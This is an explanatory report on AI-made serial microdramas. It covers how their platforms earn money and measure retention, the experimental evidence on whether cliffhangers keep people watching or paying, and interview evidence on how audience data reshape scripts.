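# AI-written serial stories tuned for retention, and the risk of manipulative engagement

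## What are AI-made serial stories, and what do their platforms measure?

A microdrama is a scripted series made to be watched on a phone held upright. It often has 40 to 100 episodes of about one to three minutes each, which together last about as long as a feature film. The form began in China, where it is called *duanju* ("short drama"). The plots rely on hidden identities, revenge and marriages of convenience, and episodes tend to end on a reversal. Examples in ChinaFile's *Exporting the Micro-Drama Machine* (2026) include an underestimated woman who turns out to be an heiress and a janitor who is secretly the richest man in the country. At first, producers filmed these series on small budgets with little-known actors. Most new titles in China now come from generative AI, which is software that produces text, pictures, video or speech on request.

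### How a series earns money

Michigan Public's *Told one minute at a time, micro dramas are soap operas*, a March 2025 piece about human-made series, describes how Britton Copeland, a 26-year-old American writer, came to pay for one. Copeland kept seeing TikTok ads for *True Heiress vs. Fake Queen Bee*, an 85-part series on the app ReelShort. The clip ended on a cliffhanger, with the conflict unresolved, and Copeland bought a pass to see the rest. Typically, the first few episodes are free, and viewers unlock more with tokens or a pass, which cost $10 to $20 a week or up to $80 a month. The app plays the episodes continuously.

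Customers like Copeland are expensive to find. In Hong Kong Economic Journal's *微短劇丨研究機構料今年收入1560億*, the research firm Media Partners Asia estimates that marketing takes up more than half of revenue outside China, and that most viewers do not pay. The business therefore depends on a paying minority, and a company that has spent money to attract a viewer has a strong reason to keep that person watching.

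Hongguo, the largest microdrama app in China, is by contrast free to watch. Its owner, ByteDance, which also owns TikTok, sells advertising on it, so income grows with the time people spend watching. Yang (2026), in *QuestMobile 2026年短剧营销行业报告*, relays data from the market researcher QuestMobile showing that in May 2026 the average user of a Chinese microdrama app watched for 26.9 hours and opened the app about 126 times, or about 13 minutes a visit. Both figures were higher than for ordinary online video. They show heavy use, but not whether people fail to control it.

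Subscriptions are a third source of income. The Indian streaming service JioHotstar sells cheap ones, according to The Straits Times' *Microdramas rake in US$20 billion as world gloms on to quick hits* (2026). A subscription service earns nothing directly when a viewer watches an extra episode; its future income from that viewer depends on whether they renew.

Serial-fiction apps use the same business model, selling novels by the chapter after a free opening, and audio-serial companies do the same with spoken episodes. One of these companies, Pocket FM, tried to expand into video with a microdrama app, Pocket TV, but closed it in 2026. In *Micro Drama or Just Drama?*, Tiwari (2026) treats the closure as a sign of how hard it is to earn money from microdramas.

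### What the AI does

"AI-made" can mean that software produces the pictures and voices, writes or revises the script, or picks which series each viewer sees.

Generative AI is now routinely used for pictures and voices. China News Service's *微短剧二季度成绩单* (2026), which covers an industry association's guide to the second quarter of 2026, reports that nearly nine in ten AI dramas show photorealistic people rather than drawn characters. AI appeals to producers because it cuts costs. *AI Made 94% of China's 550,000 Micro-Dramas This Year* (Xu, 2026) cites an estimate of 50,000 to 100,000 yuan for a 100-minute AI title, against 500,000 to 1 million yuan for one with actors and cameras. At the low end of the market, *The rise of AI-generated micro-dramas* (Lu, 2026) profiles an office worker with a background in civil engineering who makes three-minute episodes alone for 1,000 to 2,000 yuan ($150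 to $300) each. Outside China, *AI-Generated Microdramas Are Real* (Patton, 2026) gives a cost of $20,000 for an hour of material. AI also saves exporters money. *Romance and suspense are carrying Chinese AI micro-dramas abroad* (Huang, 2026) repeats a provincial newspaper's figure that AI translation and dubbing cut the cost of a foreign version by more than 90%.

There is much less evidence that AI writes the stories. The association's guide describes AI as starting to move beyond visuals into "script breakdown", the division of a script into scenes and shots. *AI-made micro-dramas boom in China as industry turns to quality* (Zhang, 2026) reports from an industry conference in Beijing that the production company Huace uses an in-house model to judge, in about half an hour, whether a novel of 1.2 million characters would adapt well. Judging a novel this way is more an editor's work than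 a writer's. At the same conference, the chief technology officer of an animation company said that no model could yet plan narrative and visual language with precision, though he has an interest in saying so because he sells production systems that keep people involved. Language models can plainly draft a one-minute scene, but it is unknown how many studios rely on them for this, because the official counts do not separate series with AI scripts from series with AI pictures. A statement such as "94% are AI dramas" is best read as describing only how the images were made.

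Video platforms chose what to show each viewer before generative AI existed. Every large one runs a recommendation system, which is software that estimates from past behaviour which items a person is most likely to watch and shows those first. Fu Mingdong, an official at a research academy under China's broadcast regulator, told the Beijing conference that such systems should not optimise for clicks alone, because deciding which content gets traffic is itself a way of guiding people. In the production that these reports describe, a studio makes one series and the recommendation system selects which viewers to show it to. Automatically rewriting the series for each viewer would be a further step.

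### How many viewers, how much money, how many series

Estimates of the Chinese audience differ by more than a factor of two. EMARKETER's *5 Charts on Microdramas in China* puts it at 354 million viewers in 2026. QuestMobile counts 851 million users in May, with duplicates removed, but it includes people whom the general video apps Douyin and Kuaishou "reached" with microdramas, which may well include those who came across an episode while scrolling. Yang (2026), in *广电总局：中国微短剧用户规模达8.5亿，月活用户超过6亿*, cites the regulator's October report, which gives 850 million users and a little over 600 million who are active in a given month. The monthly figure is more useful for studying habits. EMARKETER must be using a much narrower definition, since QuestMobile found 430 million users in September on Hongguo alone. Media Partners Asia estimates that about one in ten people worldwide watches microdramas.

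The same firm expects the market to reach $20 billion worldwide in 2026, with $15.2 billion in China and $4.8 billion elsewhere. The Chinese regulator puts the market outside China above $6 billion, up 67% in a year. The research company DataEye also puts it above $6 billion but estimates growth at about 50%, according to Yicai Global's *AI Cuts Costs in USD6 Billion Overseas Short Drama Market* (2026), so the two must disagree about the market's size in 2025. A Beijing industry association projects more than 120 billion yuan (about $18 billion) for China, but it appears to be measuring the industry's output value, which may differ from what viewers and advertisers pay. Diandian's *China Short-Form Drama Global Market Research Report 2026* (2026) gives a much lower figure of just over $2 billion for Chinese short dramas' earnings abroad in 2025, but it covers only in-app purchases and so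 omits advertising. Most of the broader estimates fit a range of roughly $15 to $18 billion in China and $5 to $6 billion elsewhere.

Chinese platforms released 33,000 microdramas in all of 2025. In the first ten months of 2026 they released nearly 550,000, according to the head of the regulator, who said that more than 94% were AI dramas. That is about 1,800 new series a day, roughly 1,700 of them AI-made.

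The AI share is uncertain. The industry association counted 122,000 AI titles out of 128,000 in the first quarter, and 153,000 out of 239,000 in the second. Xu points out that the two bodies' figures cannot both be right under one definition, because even if every series released since June were AI-made, the association's count would allow an AI share of at most 83%, or about 1,500 series a day. Xu suspects that the two bodies classify animated comic dramas differently, but could find no published definition from either. The association's guide also includes series with episodes of up to 20 minutes, much longer than those of the usual microdrama. These figures count releases, not the series still online. By mid-September, platforms had taken down 68,000 titles for breaking content rules, according to an official briefing covered in Chen (2026), *China’s micro-drama users surpass 800 million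 as market tops 100 billion yuan*.

Estimates for the rest of the world give only the AI-generated share of titles, with no daily count. Media Partners Asia estimates that about 75% of this year's new titles on apps outside China are AI-generated. The regulator puts the share for Chinese exports alone at over 60%.

AI dramas' share of viewing is much smaller than their share of titles. They received 4% of "core plays", according to a figure that Xu traces to the association's first-quarter guide. Xu treats the figure as an order of magnitude, and the commentary that quotes it doesn't define "core plays". According to DataEye, there were about 50 AI titles for every filmed one during the Spring Festival holiday, but the filmed titles drew 25 times as many plays in total, or some 1,250 times as many per title. A vice president of the technology company Kunlun Tech counted about 2,450 hits among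 the 490,000 microdramas of the first nine months, or 0.5%. Most of the top titles on the apps outside China are also live action.

Some evidence points the other way, mostly revenue figures. Sina's *AI短剧国内用户破6亿* (2026) reports DataEye's estimate that AI dramas took in over 22 billion yuan in China between January and May and could reach 40 billion for the year. That would be a third of the projected market, which is hard to reconcile with 4% of plays unless the two sources define AI dramas very differently. Patton reports that AI series are driving subscriptions and retention for companies outside China. Huang repeats a newspaper report of one that cost 3,000 yuan and took in more than $500,000 in 72 hours. One hit is weak evidence about other series, but it explains why studios keep trying. Because failures cost so little, a company can release many series, check their metrics, and spend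 its advertising money on the few that hold an audience. Which series it promotes therefore depends largely on which metrics it uses.

### Completion, continuation, return and conversion

Platforms rely mainly on four measures. The *completion rate* is the share of viewers who watch an episode or a whole series to the end. The *continuation rate* is the share of viewers finishing one episode who start the next. The *return rate*, which the industry usually calls retention, is the share of viewers who come back after a stated time, such as a day or a month. *Conversion* is the step from free viewing to paying.

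Suppose that 10,000 people start a 60-episode series whose first ten episodes are free. The numbers here are invented.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Completion rate of episode 1 | 8,000 of 10,000 watch it to the end | 80% |
| Continuation rate, episode 1 to 2 | 6,000 of those 8,000 start episode 2 | 75% |
| Return rate after one day | 2,000 of 10,000 open the app the next day | 20% |
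| Conversion | 300 of 10,000 buy tokens | 3% |
| Completion rate of the series | 200 of 10,000 finish episode 60 | 2% |

If only 1,500 people reach the paywall, the same 300 buyers are 20% of those who had to decide whether to pay. A company can therefore truthfully quote either 3% or 20%, depending on which group it uses as the denominator.

Small differences in retention also compound over a long series. If the same share *p* of each episode's audience goes on to the next, the share of the original audience that reaches episode *n* is *p*^(*n* − 1). In a 60-episode series, about 17% of the original audience reaches the last episode if *p* is 97%, and about 30% if *p* is 98%. Real audiences drop off fastest at the start, so the formula is only a rough approximation, but it shows why a gain of one percentage point at every episode ending matters so much to a platform.

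Each of these four measures leaves something out. A one-minute episode is easy to complete, and even a phone left playing on a table counts as a completion. A low completion rate for a series is also ambiguous, since the people who stopped may have been bored, short of money, or satisfied with what they had seen. Continuation is even harder to interpret when the next episode starts automatically, because viewers who do nothing are counted as continuing. It can also rise while the audience shrinks, because a dull first episode drives away all but the keenest viewers, who then continue at a high rate. A return rate does not distinguish between a viewer who missed the story and one who responded to a notification. Conversion counts a person who spends $1 the same as one who spends $80, and it ignores refunds and regret. A platform would have to ask people what they meant to do before they opened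 the app and whether they were glad afterwards, since none of the four measures shows this.

Recommendation systems also affect completion rates. If the software shows a revenge story mainly to people who love revenge stories, its completion rate will be high partly because of the matching. To measure the effect of a change in the story itself, a platform can run an A/B test, an experiment that assigns viewers at random to one of two versions and compares what they do. Half of the 10,000 viewers might get an episode 1 that ends just before a slap, and the other half one that ends just after it. Because the groups differ only by chance, a clear difference in how many start episode 2 comes from the ending. *Lessons from China's Short-Drama Boom* (Li, Xiong and Sun, 2026) describes Chinese platforms as continuously testing and optimizing content on real-time audience data. The company chooses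 beforehand which measure decides the winner. If that measure is continuation, an ending that viewers enjoyed and an ending that merely kept them from putting the phone down can get the same score.

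## Do cliffhangers make people keep watching?

Writers used cliffhangers long before anyone measured how many people kept reading or watching. According to the reference article *Cliffhanger*, each night in *One Thousand and One Nights* ends on one, and Victorian serial novels took up the device in the 1840s. Readers reportedly stood on the docks of New York Harbor waiting for the ship carrying the next instalment of Charles Dickens's *The Old Curiosity Shop*, a story retold in University at Buffalo's *UB study finds that cliffhangers keep audiences…* (2023). Soap operas made unresolved endings a daily routine. Wirz, Ort and colleagues (2022) note in *The Role of Cliffhangers in Serial Entertainment* that television writers also put cliffhangers in the middle of episodes to stop people changing channel during the advertisements.

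That history is good evidence that writers believe cliffhangers keep people watching, but few experiments test the belief, and most of those are small. All the experiments described below use human-made stories or no story at all, so none tests an AI-made serial. They suggest that an unfinished story does draw people onward. It is still unclear how much stopping at a more suspenseful moment adds.

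### Suspense, surprise and where to cut

Why should stopping at one second pull harder than stopping at another? The economists Ely, Frankel and Kamenica (2015) offer a definition in *Suspense and Surprise* that gives an answer. They describe an audience by its beliefs, meaning the probability it gives to each way the story might turn out. Suspense is high when those beliefs may be about to move a long way, and surprise is high when they have just done so. At any moment in the story:

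- suspense = *u*(expected value of Σ(next belief − present belief)²)
- surprise = *u*(Σ(present belief − previous belief)²)

The Σ adds up the possible outcomes. The function *u* converts the squared movement into enjoyment, and doubling the squared movement less than doubles the enjoyment. In the economists' basic version, *u* is a square root. Total enjoyment is the sum of *u* over all the moments of the story.

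In a typical microdrama, the heroine may or may not be a missing heiress, and the next scene might reveal her DNA test result. A viewer who thinks the odds are even holds a belief of 0.5, which will move by 0.5 to either 1 or 0, so the squared move is 0.25. A viewer who is already 90% sure faces a 0.9 chance of a move of 0.1 and a 0.1 chance of a move of 0.9, so the expected squared move is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. These figures are the variances of the belief about one outcome. The formula counts both outcomes, "heiress" and "not the heiress", which doubles the figures to 0.5 and 0.18 and leaves their ratio the same. Surprise can still be greater for the viewer who was 90% sure. If the test shows that she is not the heiress, that viewer's belief moves by 0.9, compared with 0.5 for the undecided viewer, though this happens only one time in ten.

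A viewer can be uncertain and still feel little suspense in this sense. If the undecided viewer expects the next scene to shift the odds only to 60–40 one way or the other, the variance is 0.01, a twenty-fifth of what it was when the envelope was about to open. A secret that a serial keeps for forty episodes therefore produces little suspense in most of them.

The strongest place to cut is therefore just before the reveal. If the episode stops with the envelope half open, the viewer's belief is still at 0.5, and all the expected movement comes in the first seconds of the next episode. If the same story is cut ten seconds later, the viewer has already had the surprise, and the next episode has to build its own uncertainty. But Ely and colleagues assume an audience that sees every scene, so their model doesn't include viewers who close the app. The idea that suspense makes viewers tap "next"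 is an extra assumption that only experiments can check.

The same arithmetic limits how much suspense a writer can get out of one question. However the writer spreads the clues, the expected squared changes in belief between the opening and the answer add up to the starting variance, which is 0.25 at even odds. Ely told Dubner, in *How to Create Suspense*, that building suspense means making careful use of a scarce resource, the ability to change someone's beliefs. Because of diminishing returns, several partial revelations create more suspense than one big one. With the square-root version, settling the heiress question in a single scene yields √0.5, or about 0.71, while splitting it into four equal steps yields 4 × √0.125, or about 1.41.

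Over those four steps, the twists become bigger and rarer, as Ely and colleagues find for suspense-maximizing plots in general. The first scene moves the viewer's belief from even odds to 0.75 in one direction or the other, say towards "heiress". The second raises that belief to about 0.85 or, with a 15% chance, drops it to 0.15. If it rose, the third scene raises it to 0.93 or, with a 9% chance, drops it to 0.07. The fourth then confirms what the viewer expects, except for a 7% chance of a complete reversal. A microdrama that ends episode after episode on a reversal doesn't follow this pattern. It can keep reversing only by opening new questions, such as another hidden identity or another rival, because each answer settles the previous question.

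The definition has some empirical support. *Expectations about future learning influence moment-to-moment feelings of suspense* (2021) describes a task based on blackjack, in which researchers could control how much the next card might change a player's prospects. The formula helped to explain how people responded. A study of real viewing is more relevant here. In *Unscripted drama*, Forrest, Tena and colleagues (2019) modelled television audiences for English Premier League football minute by minute, using close to 50,000 observations, and found that suspense and surprise partly drove how many people were watching. Unlike an episode with a cliffhanger, however, a football match settles the outcome by the end, and nobody chooses to stop it just before a goal. For written fiction, software can now estimate beliefs about the ending. Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Spoiler Alert*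 by having a language model guess the ending repeatedly.

### Two effects that people confuse

Scholars have usually explained the pull of a cliffhanger by the Zeigarnik effect. In 1927 the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik gave people a series of small tasks, interrupted some of them, and reported that people later remembered the interrupted ones better. A year later Maria Ovsiankina reported that people left alone with an interrupted task tended to go back to it. This second result, the Ovsiankina effect, is the one that matters for whether people keep watching, because a viewer might remember a cliffhanger vividly and never open the app again.

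Research supports a tendency to resume interrupted tasks, but not to remember them better than finished ones. In *Interruption, recall and resumption*, a 2025 meta-analysis, Ghibellini and Meier pooled 59 publications. Across the 38 with a usable measure of memory, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every finished one, which is no advantage. Zeigarnik's own figure was 1.90, partly because she averaged each person's ratio. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four finished ones, and another recalls four and eight. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, even though together they recalled 12 of each. Correcting for this lowers Zeigarnik's result to 1.61, still far above most later results.

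The average resumption rate for interrupted tasks across 21 publications was 67%, with individual results ranging from 36% to 100%. Ghibellini and Meier compare this average with a chance rate of 50%, but they warn that the studies share no common baseline and that the figure is only indicative. The warning deserves more weight than the comparison, because some experimenters left the room and watched whether people picked up the half-done puzzle, and it is hard to know how many would have picked up any puzzle to pass the time. Other results are more persuasive. In a 1933 study, people went back to the interrupted task even when they had interesting alternatives. The experiment closest to a phone app, from 2020, had 875 people play Bejeweled, an online game. When a fake network message asked them to wait 60 seconds, about 74% dismissed it and went on playing.

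It is unclear how far these findings carry over to stories. People in these experiments were stringing beads, tracing figures or fitting jigsaw pieces. They had taken on a goal and could reach it through their own effort, whereas a viewer has no task to perform and cannot change what happens. The interruption was also unexpected, while microdrama viewers know one is coming every minute or two. The biggest difference may be that someone who goes back to a jigsaw can finish it and leave, but a viewer who goes on to episode 13 gets the answer to episode 12 and, within two minutes, another interruption. If the Ovsiankina effect applies to serials at all, a serial can trigger it dozens of times, which no laboratory task in the meta-analysis was designed to do.

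### Experiments that change the ending

Wirz and colleagues ran the most careful test with television. They recruited 133 people, aged 18 to 30, at a Swiss university and showed most of them three or four episodes of a crime or drama series that was new to them: *Orphan Black*, *The Sinner*, *How to Get Away with Murder* or *Sense8*. After nearly three hours of viewing, the last episode stopped either at a cliffhanger or at a calm point a few minutes away from it, between one action and the next. The larger story remained unfinished in both versions. A third group watched a documentary series about energy.

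The cliffhangers raised tension. On a questionnaire about feelings such as nervousness and distress, viewers averaged 2.23 after a cliffhanger and 1.68 after a calm ending, and they also reported more arousal after a cliffhanger. Cortisol, a stress hormone that normally falls in the evening, fell after the calm endings but not after the cliffhangers, though people varied a great deal. Skin conductance showed no clear difference. There was also no clear difference in how much viewers enjoyed the series or wanted to continue it. They wanted to continue the dramas more than the documentary.

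The study by Wirz and colleagues does not show that cliffhangers fail in microdramas. The researchers asked people, after a long evening in a laboratory, how likely they were to continue the series at some later time, which is closer to measuring a return rate than a continuation rate. A microdrama viewer decides within seconds, with the next episode one swipe away or already starting by itself, and the researchers suggest that cliffhangers may matter more at that moment. With 133 people, their sample was also too small to detect anything below a medium-sized effect. They would have missed a gain of one percentage point per episode, which compounds into a large gain over a whole series.

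Katherine Schibler, Lindsay Hahn and Melanie Green found nearly the opposite pattern with written stories. In two experiments described by the University at Buffalo, nearly 500 participants in total read the same narrative with one of three endings: the hero wins, the villain wins, or the story stops at the climax. In both experiments, readers of the cliffhanger wanted another instalment more than readers who saw the hero win, and in the second they also wanted it more than readers who saw the villain win. But they did not report significantly more suspense, and their enjoyment did not differ significantly from that of the other groups.

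Cliffhangers increased suspense but not the wish to continue in the Swiss experiment, while in the American one they increased the wish to continue but not suspense. The comparison groups probably explain much of this difference. In the American experiment, Schibler and colleagues compared an open story with a closed one, and people unsurprisingly want the next part of a story that has not ended. In the Swiss one, Wirz and colleagues compared two open stories, one cut at a tense point and the other at a calm one. Their comparison is closer to the choice a microdrama studio makes, since every episode but the last leaves the story unfinished anyway. Both teams measured whether people said they wanted to continue, not whether they actually did.

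### A cut in front of a paywall

Two other sets of experiments are relevant to the moment when free episodes run out, though neither used a serial. In *Can't finish what you started?*, Kupor, Reich and Shiv (2015) showed people a video of a comedian telling an anecdote. The video "malfunctioned" just before the punch line for some people and several seconds before the final joke began for others, while the rest saw it all. Everyone then looked at pairs of products in five categories and could either pick one or keep searching. Those who had missed the punch line picked a product 2.50 times out of five on average, compared with 1.79 for those interrupted earlier and 1.48 for those who saw the whole clip. In a later experiment, people chose from a set of chocolates and believed the choice was real. Those who had missed the punch line looked at about five chocolates before settling on one, and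 the others looked at about seven.

Kupor and colleagues attribute this to an unmet need for closure that carries over into unrelated decisions. The finding supports the idea that the timing of a cut matters, and it might encourage a company that sells tokens. But the evidence is shaky. The groups were small, several results were of borderline statistical significance, and the researchers excluded 50 people from the first experiment, which left 87. They did not measure whether anyone wanted to see the rest of the clip.

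An unfinished ending can backfire when people have to pay to read on. In *This article is… Consumer reactions to unfinished teasers for digital content*, Mandler, Cziehso and colleagues (2024) gave 143 students two vouchers worth €0.50 each, which they could spend on a news article about jobs in their field or on small goods such as a chocolate bar. All of them read the same preview of the article, except that for half of them it ended with a complete sentence and for the other half it broke off a few words into the next one. Among students who saw the complete ending, 33.3% bought the article, compared with 18.3% of those who saw the unfinished one. This is one of the few results in this literature based on how people spent something of value.

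When the content was free, the effect reversed. In three experiments, two with articles and one with a video about Bitcoin, people who saw the unfinished preview said they were more likely to read or watch the rest than people who saw the complete one. In the first experiment, their average ratings were 4.27 and 3.30 respectively on a seven-point scale. Mandler and colleagues argue that an unfinished ending makes people curious in both cases, but a request for payment also makes them notice that somebody is trying to influence them. In a pilot study, nearly half of those who met a paywall described feeling manipulated, compared with none of those who had free access.

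The harm to sales is less certain than the 18% and 33% figures suggest. In the last and largest experiment, which was preregistered and had 400 participants, the broken ending made the sales pitch more obvious but did not lower the stated intention to buy. Hardly anyone in that experiment wanted to pay under either version, so there was little room for a drop. A news preview that stops mid-sentence is also much cruder than a story that has built towards its climax for ten episodes. Britton Copeland, the ReelShort customer, bought a pass straight after a cliffhanger. Still, the results are a reason to expect that cliffhangers help apps funded by advertising, such as Hongguo, more reliably than they help those that must persuade viewers to pay.

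### When viewers want the suspense

Hahn describes a cliffhanger as something done to viewers: "We don't like suspense. We like when suspense is resolved". On this account, tension is unpleasant and people keep watching to get rid of it. Ely and colleagues instead model suspense as a pleasure in itself, and in their model a story that reveals everything at once provides the least suspense. If they are right, a viewer who swipes to the next episode is getting what they came for, much like a football fan who stays because the score is level.

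Some evidence supports this kinder view. Mandler and colleagues summarize seven experiments by Ruan and others, in which almost 2,000 participants read trivia facts either all at once or as a teaser followed by the answer. People enjoyed the facts more with the teaser, but when given the choice, they preferred to have everything at once. Asking viewers which format they would pick may therefore be a poor way to judge cliffhangers. The teasers in these experiments were followed by answers, so the results don't support withholding an answer indefinitely.

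Other results suggest that people like stories to be resolved. In a 2007 experiment quoted in the blog post *What type of ending do people enjoy most in horror movies?*, researchers edited four horror films so that the evil was either destroyed or revived at the last moment. Viewers preferred to see it destroyed, especially those who watched for gore or thrills. *The More You Watch, the More You Get?* (2022) found, in an experiment with 80 people, that watching several episodes in one sitting slightly reduced both absorption in the story and enjoyment. A high continuation rate is therefore weak evidence that viewers are enjoying themselves more.

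In theory, a serial that never delivers what it sets up should lose its audience. Ely and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary mystery writer, Mrs. X. Her clues all point to the butler, but she is tempted to reveal on the last page that the maid did it, because that would be a bigger surprise. If she does this in every book, her readers learn to ignore the clues, their beliefs about who did it stop changing, and the books lose both suspense and surprise. To surprise readers at all, she must sometimes make the butler guilty. The economists suspect that competition makes this restraint harder, because each writer wants to seem more exciting than the others.

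Mrs. X has a reputation to protect. A studio that releases a cheap AI-made serial under no known author's name, among well over a thousand others that day, has much less to lose, and viewers who feel cheated may blame the app or the whole genre. This is an inference from the model. The experiments above cannot confirm it, because the longest lasted about three hours and none followed an audience through a series of repeated false promises. A cut before the reveal can raise the continuation rate for the very next episode, but that rate would not capture the effect of overusing such cuts, which would appear much later, in people who stop halfway through the series or do not come back for another.

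## How do audience data change the script?

Studios act on audience numbers even though the psychology of cliffhangers is unsettled. *Audience in the Loop* (Cao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of how they do this. The study, presented at CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, is based on interviews with 28 people in the trade. Of these, 24 make microdramas, as writers, directors, producers or actors, and the other four are traditional screenwriters included for comparison. A few of the teams use generative AI, but the study is mainly evidence about human-made series.

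The researchers first interviewed their colleagues, who introduced them to others, a method called snowball sampling. This helps researchers reach people in a closed industry, but people who know one another may also share habits. The researchers did not compare the interviews with scripts or platform data, and they note that interviewees could rarely link specific feedback to a specific revision. The study is good evidence that the practices below exist, but it doesn't reliably show how common they are.

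### From trending list to rewrite

A microdrama usually goes from idea to release in a few weeks, and sometimes in days. Interviewees start with the topic, looking at what is trending on Douyin, Kuaishou and TikTok and at the comments and memes around it. Two screenwriters watch for combinations such as "system + CEO" and "rebirth + revenge". In a "system" story, a game-like voice gives the hero tasks and powers. In a "rebirth" story, a betrayed character wakes up years earlier and remembers who betrayed them.

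Some teams then post short clips before they release the series, to test reactions to a pairing of characters, a costume or a plot turn. Changing a clip is much cheaper than changing a finished series. But a clip can only test what works without the rest of the story, so this method probably favours a slap over a slow change of heart.

The next test comes at release. Many series run on mini programs, which are small apps inside the messaging service WeChat. Interviewees said that a new series there gets almost no viewers unless the recommendation system picks it up or the producer pays for promotion. One director said that when the first numbers are poor, the team buys "targeted traffic", which means paying to show the series to selected kinds of people, and then watches the data for about 30 minutes. The team hopes to raise the early figures enough for the system to start recommending the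 series more widely on its own. If that doesn't happen, the series soon stops reaching viewers.

Half an hour is very little time to judge a story, because even a viewer who never pauses will get through only 20 to 30 episodes of 60 to 90 seconds each. The numbers are also noisy. Suppose that 75% of the people who finish episode 1 start episode 2, and that a better ending would raise this to 76%. An A/B test would need about 29,000 viewers in each group to detect that gain four times out of five at the usual standard of statistical significance. With 1,000 in each group, it could reliably detect only a gain of about five percentage points. A quick check on bought traffic will therefore favor large, early effects, such as a shocking first scene, and miss most of what a writer does later.

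Audience data can change a series partway through if the team releases episodes while still shooting, as some do on Douyin or Kuaishou. One creator saw that viewers liked a particular actor and gave that actor more close-ups in later episodes. A screenwriter described using completion rates and shares to find the segments people liked best, then adding similar material to the episodes that followed. Most companies, however, shoot a whole series in one batch, so their data arrive too late to change it. They use the data for the next series instead, in meetings where the team decides whether to continue a storyline, expand it or try something else. Cao and colleagues say that rewriting in response to live comments is not yet standard across the industry.

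AI production could make it more common to replace episodes after release, because a studio that generates its episodes can do so without calling back the cast. This is an inference from how the technology works, and the interviews do not show studios doing this routinely.

### The second male lead

One screenwriter told the researchers that early viewers of *Mr. Li, please sign for your twins, a boy and a girl* kept commenting that the second male lead was more handsome, so the team revised the script to give him more scenes and close-ups. By episode four, the screenwriter said, likes had risen by 115%, comments by 70% and shares by 263%.

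The example is decent evidence that comments changed a script, but much weaker evidence that the new script caused the rise, because nobody knows what episode four would have scored without the extra scenes.

The increases may simply reflect a larger audience. Episode four had 2.15 times as many likes as before, 1.7 times as many comments and 3.63 times as many shares. If views had doubled, likes per view would have risen by only about 8%, comments per view would have fallen by 15%, and shares per view would have risen by about 80%. If views had quadrupled, all three would have fallen per view. A change in audience size is quite likely, because teams buy traffic and the recommendation system widens a show's reach once it does well.

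The mix of viewers changes too, since those who reach episode four are keener and more inclined to press "like". Episode four may also have had a better scene for reasons unrelated to the second male lead. The screenwriter also chose which case to tell, and a team that promoted a supporting actor and saw no effect would have had less reason to mention it.

An A/B test of episode four, with and without the extra scenes, would deal with most of these problems. Testing with live actors means shooting and editing additional material, but a second version of a generated video is cheap, so AI-made serials could give studios far better evidence about which changes work. Studios would also get much better at raising whichever metric they chose. Likes and shares would still not show whether more people had kept watching, paid or enjoyed the serial.

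Comments may be a poor guide to what viewers want. Interviewees told Cao and colleagues that a small group of very active users writes most of them, and that paid promotion can inflate both views and comment counts. One director said that AI-generated comments are now commonly used to make a series look lively, and had stopped reading comments because it was impossible to tell which were real. If that is right, a studio could end up rewriting a plot in response to AI-generated praise. Smaller producers often cannot see the full data, so they rely on third-party rankings or on the platform's automatic summaries of popular keywords, which one creator considered nearly useless for creative work.

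### Why the effort goes into the opening episodes

Several of the microdrama makers in the study described the usual structure as "a strong opening, rapid plot reversals, and a paywall to resolve suspense". Writers for American apps describe the same priorities. In *Writing for microdramas, aka verticals*, the screenwriter John August (2025) published anonymous letters from two of them. One had spent six months writing for ReelShort at $22 an hour. This writer said the first ten chapters were rewritten repeatedly "until all the joy was taken out of them", while the rest of the story got little oversight because the company did not expect people to watch it.

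The letter does not give the position of the paywall, but ten chapters is about the length of a typical free opening, and a company has a financial reason to concentrate on it. In the invented series used earlier, 1,500 of 10,000 viewers reach the paywall and 300 pay. Several thousand people who might still become customers will see an improvement to episode 5, while at most 300 will see one to episode 50, and all of them have already paid something.

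Advertising costs add to the pressure. Suppose the company spends $1 on ads for each person who starts the series, and each buyer spends $40. If 3% of viewers buy, the company takes in $1.20 per viewer and has good reason to buy as many more ads as it can. If 2% buy, it takes in 80 cents per viewer and should stop advertising. A difference of one percentage point in conversion therefore determines whether the series gets a large audience or almost none. One screenwriter in the Chinese study described a common view in the industry that the script sets the minimum revenue and the advertising strategy sets the maximum. An editor added that good ad placement can turn a series into a hit even when it is much like the others.

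This gives writers a reason to plan conflicts around the paywall. ChinaFile describes a typical scene in which a slap lands and the camera holds on the person who will suffer for it four episodes later. If the slap comes in episode 8 and the free episodes end at 10, viewers have to pay to see the revenge. *The Conversion game*, a 2026 study of the Chinese industry, is named for the conversion of viewers into immediate revenue. It treats such production as different in kind from the "subscription game" that streaming services play and the "visibility game" of online influencers.

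The pressure should be weaker for apps that keep earning money from later episodes. Some apps sell tokens for single episodes, and others, such as Hongguo, are funded by advertising and earn something each time a viewer watches another episode. These companies have more reason to take care over episode 50. I know of no study that compares scripts across payment systems, so this is a prediction.

### Why plots grow alike

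When many studios read the same lists, they make similar series. Cao and colleagues' interviewees described reusing proven templates and making characters obviously good or bad, so that viewers can tell within seconds whom to support. A director who makes dramas about everyday emotions said, "Whenever I film something else, traffic declines."

A trending list can mislead even a well-meaning producer because it shows hits and leaves out failures. Suppose studios release 1,000 revenge stories and 100 workplace comedies, and 1% of each become hits. The list will show ten revenge stories and one comedy, although the two genres were equally likely to succeed. A producer who concludes that revenge works better will make another revenge story, and next month's list will favor revenge even more. To correct the mistake, the producer would need to know how many titles were released in each genre.

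Writers and viewers may both tire of scripts shaped by audience data. Interviewees described burnout among writers and fatigue among audiences, and one screenwriter had left a company over the conflict between market demands and personal expression. *We don’t want to commit as micro-drama creators* (Zhang and Lin, 2026) found that standardized stories and reliance on performance figures contribute to lasting shame among people who make microdramas. The second writer who wrote to August, paid about $40 an hour with benefits, also called the stories "reverse-engineered around data-driven formulas" but compared the work to a fill-in-the-blanks puzzle that could be fun.

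All of this is testimony from people in the industry. Cao and colleagues did not measure how similar the plots are or whether they have become more similar, and popular fiction relied on formulas long before audience dashboards existed.

### Two companies that connect the data to AI writing

In the Chinese interviews, audience data and AI writing mostly remain separate. Writers use language models for ideas, characters and plot outlines, but said the models could not produce a publishable script alone because the dialogue was flat and the structure weak. Two companies outside China describe a closer connection, though nearly all the details come from the companies themselves.

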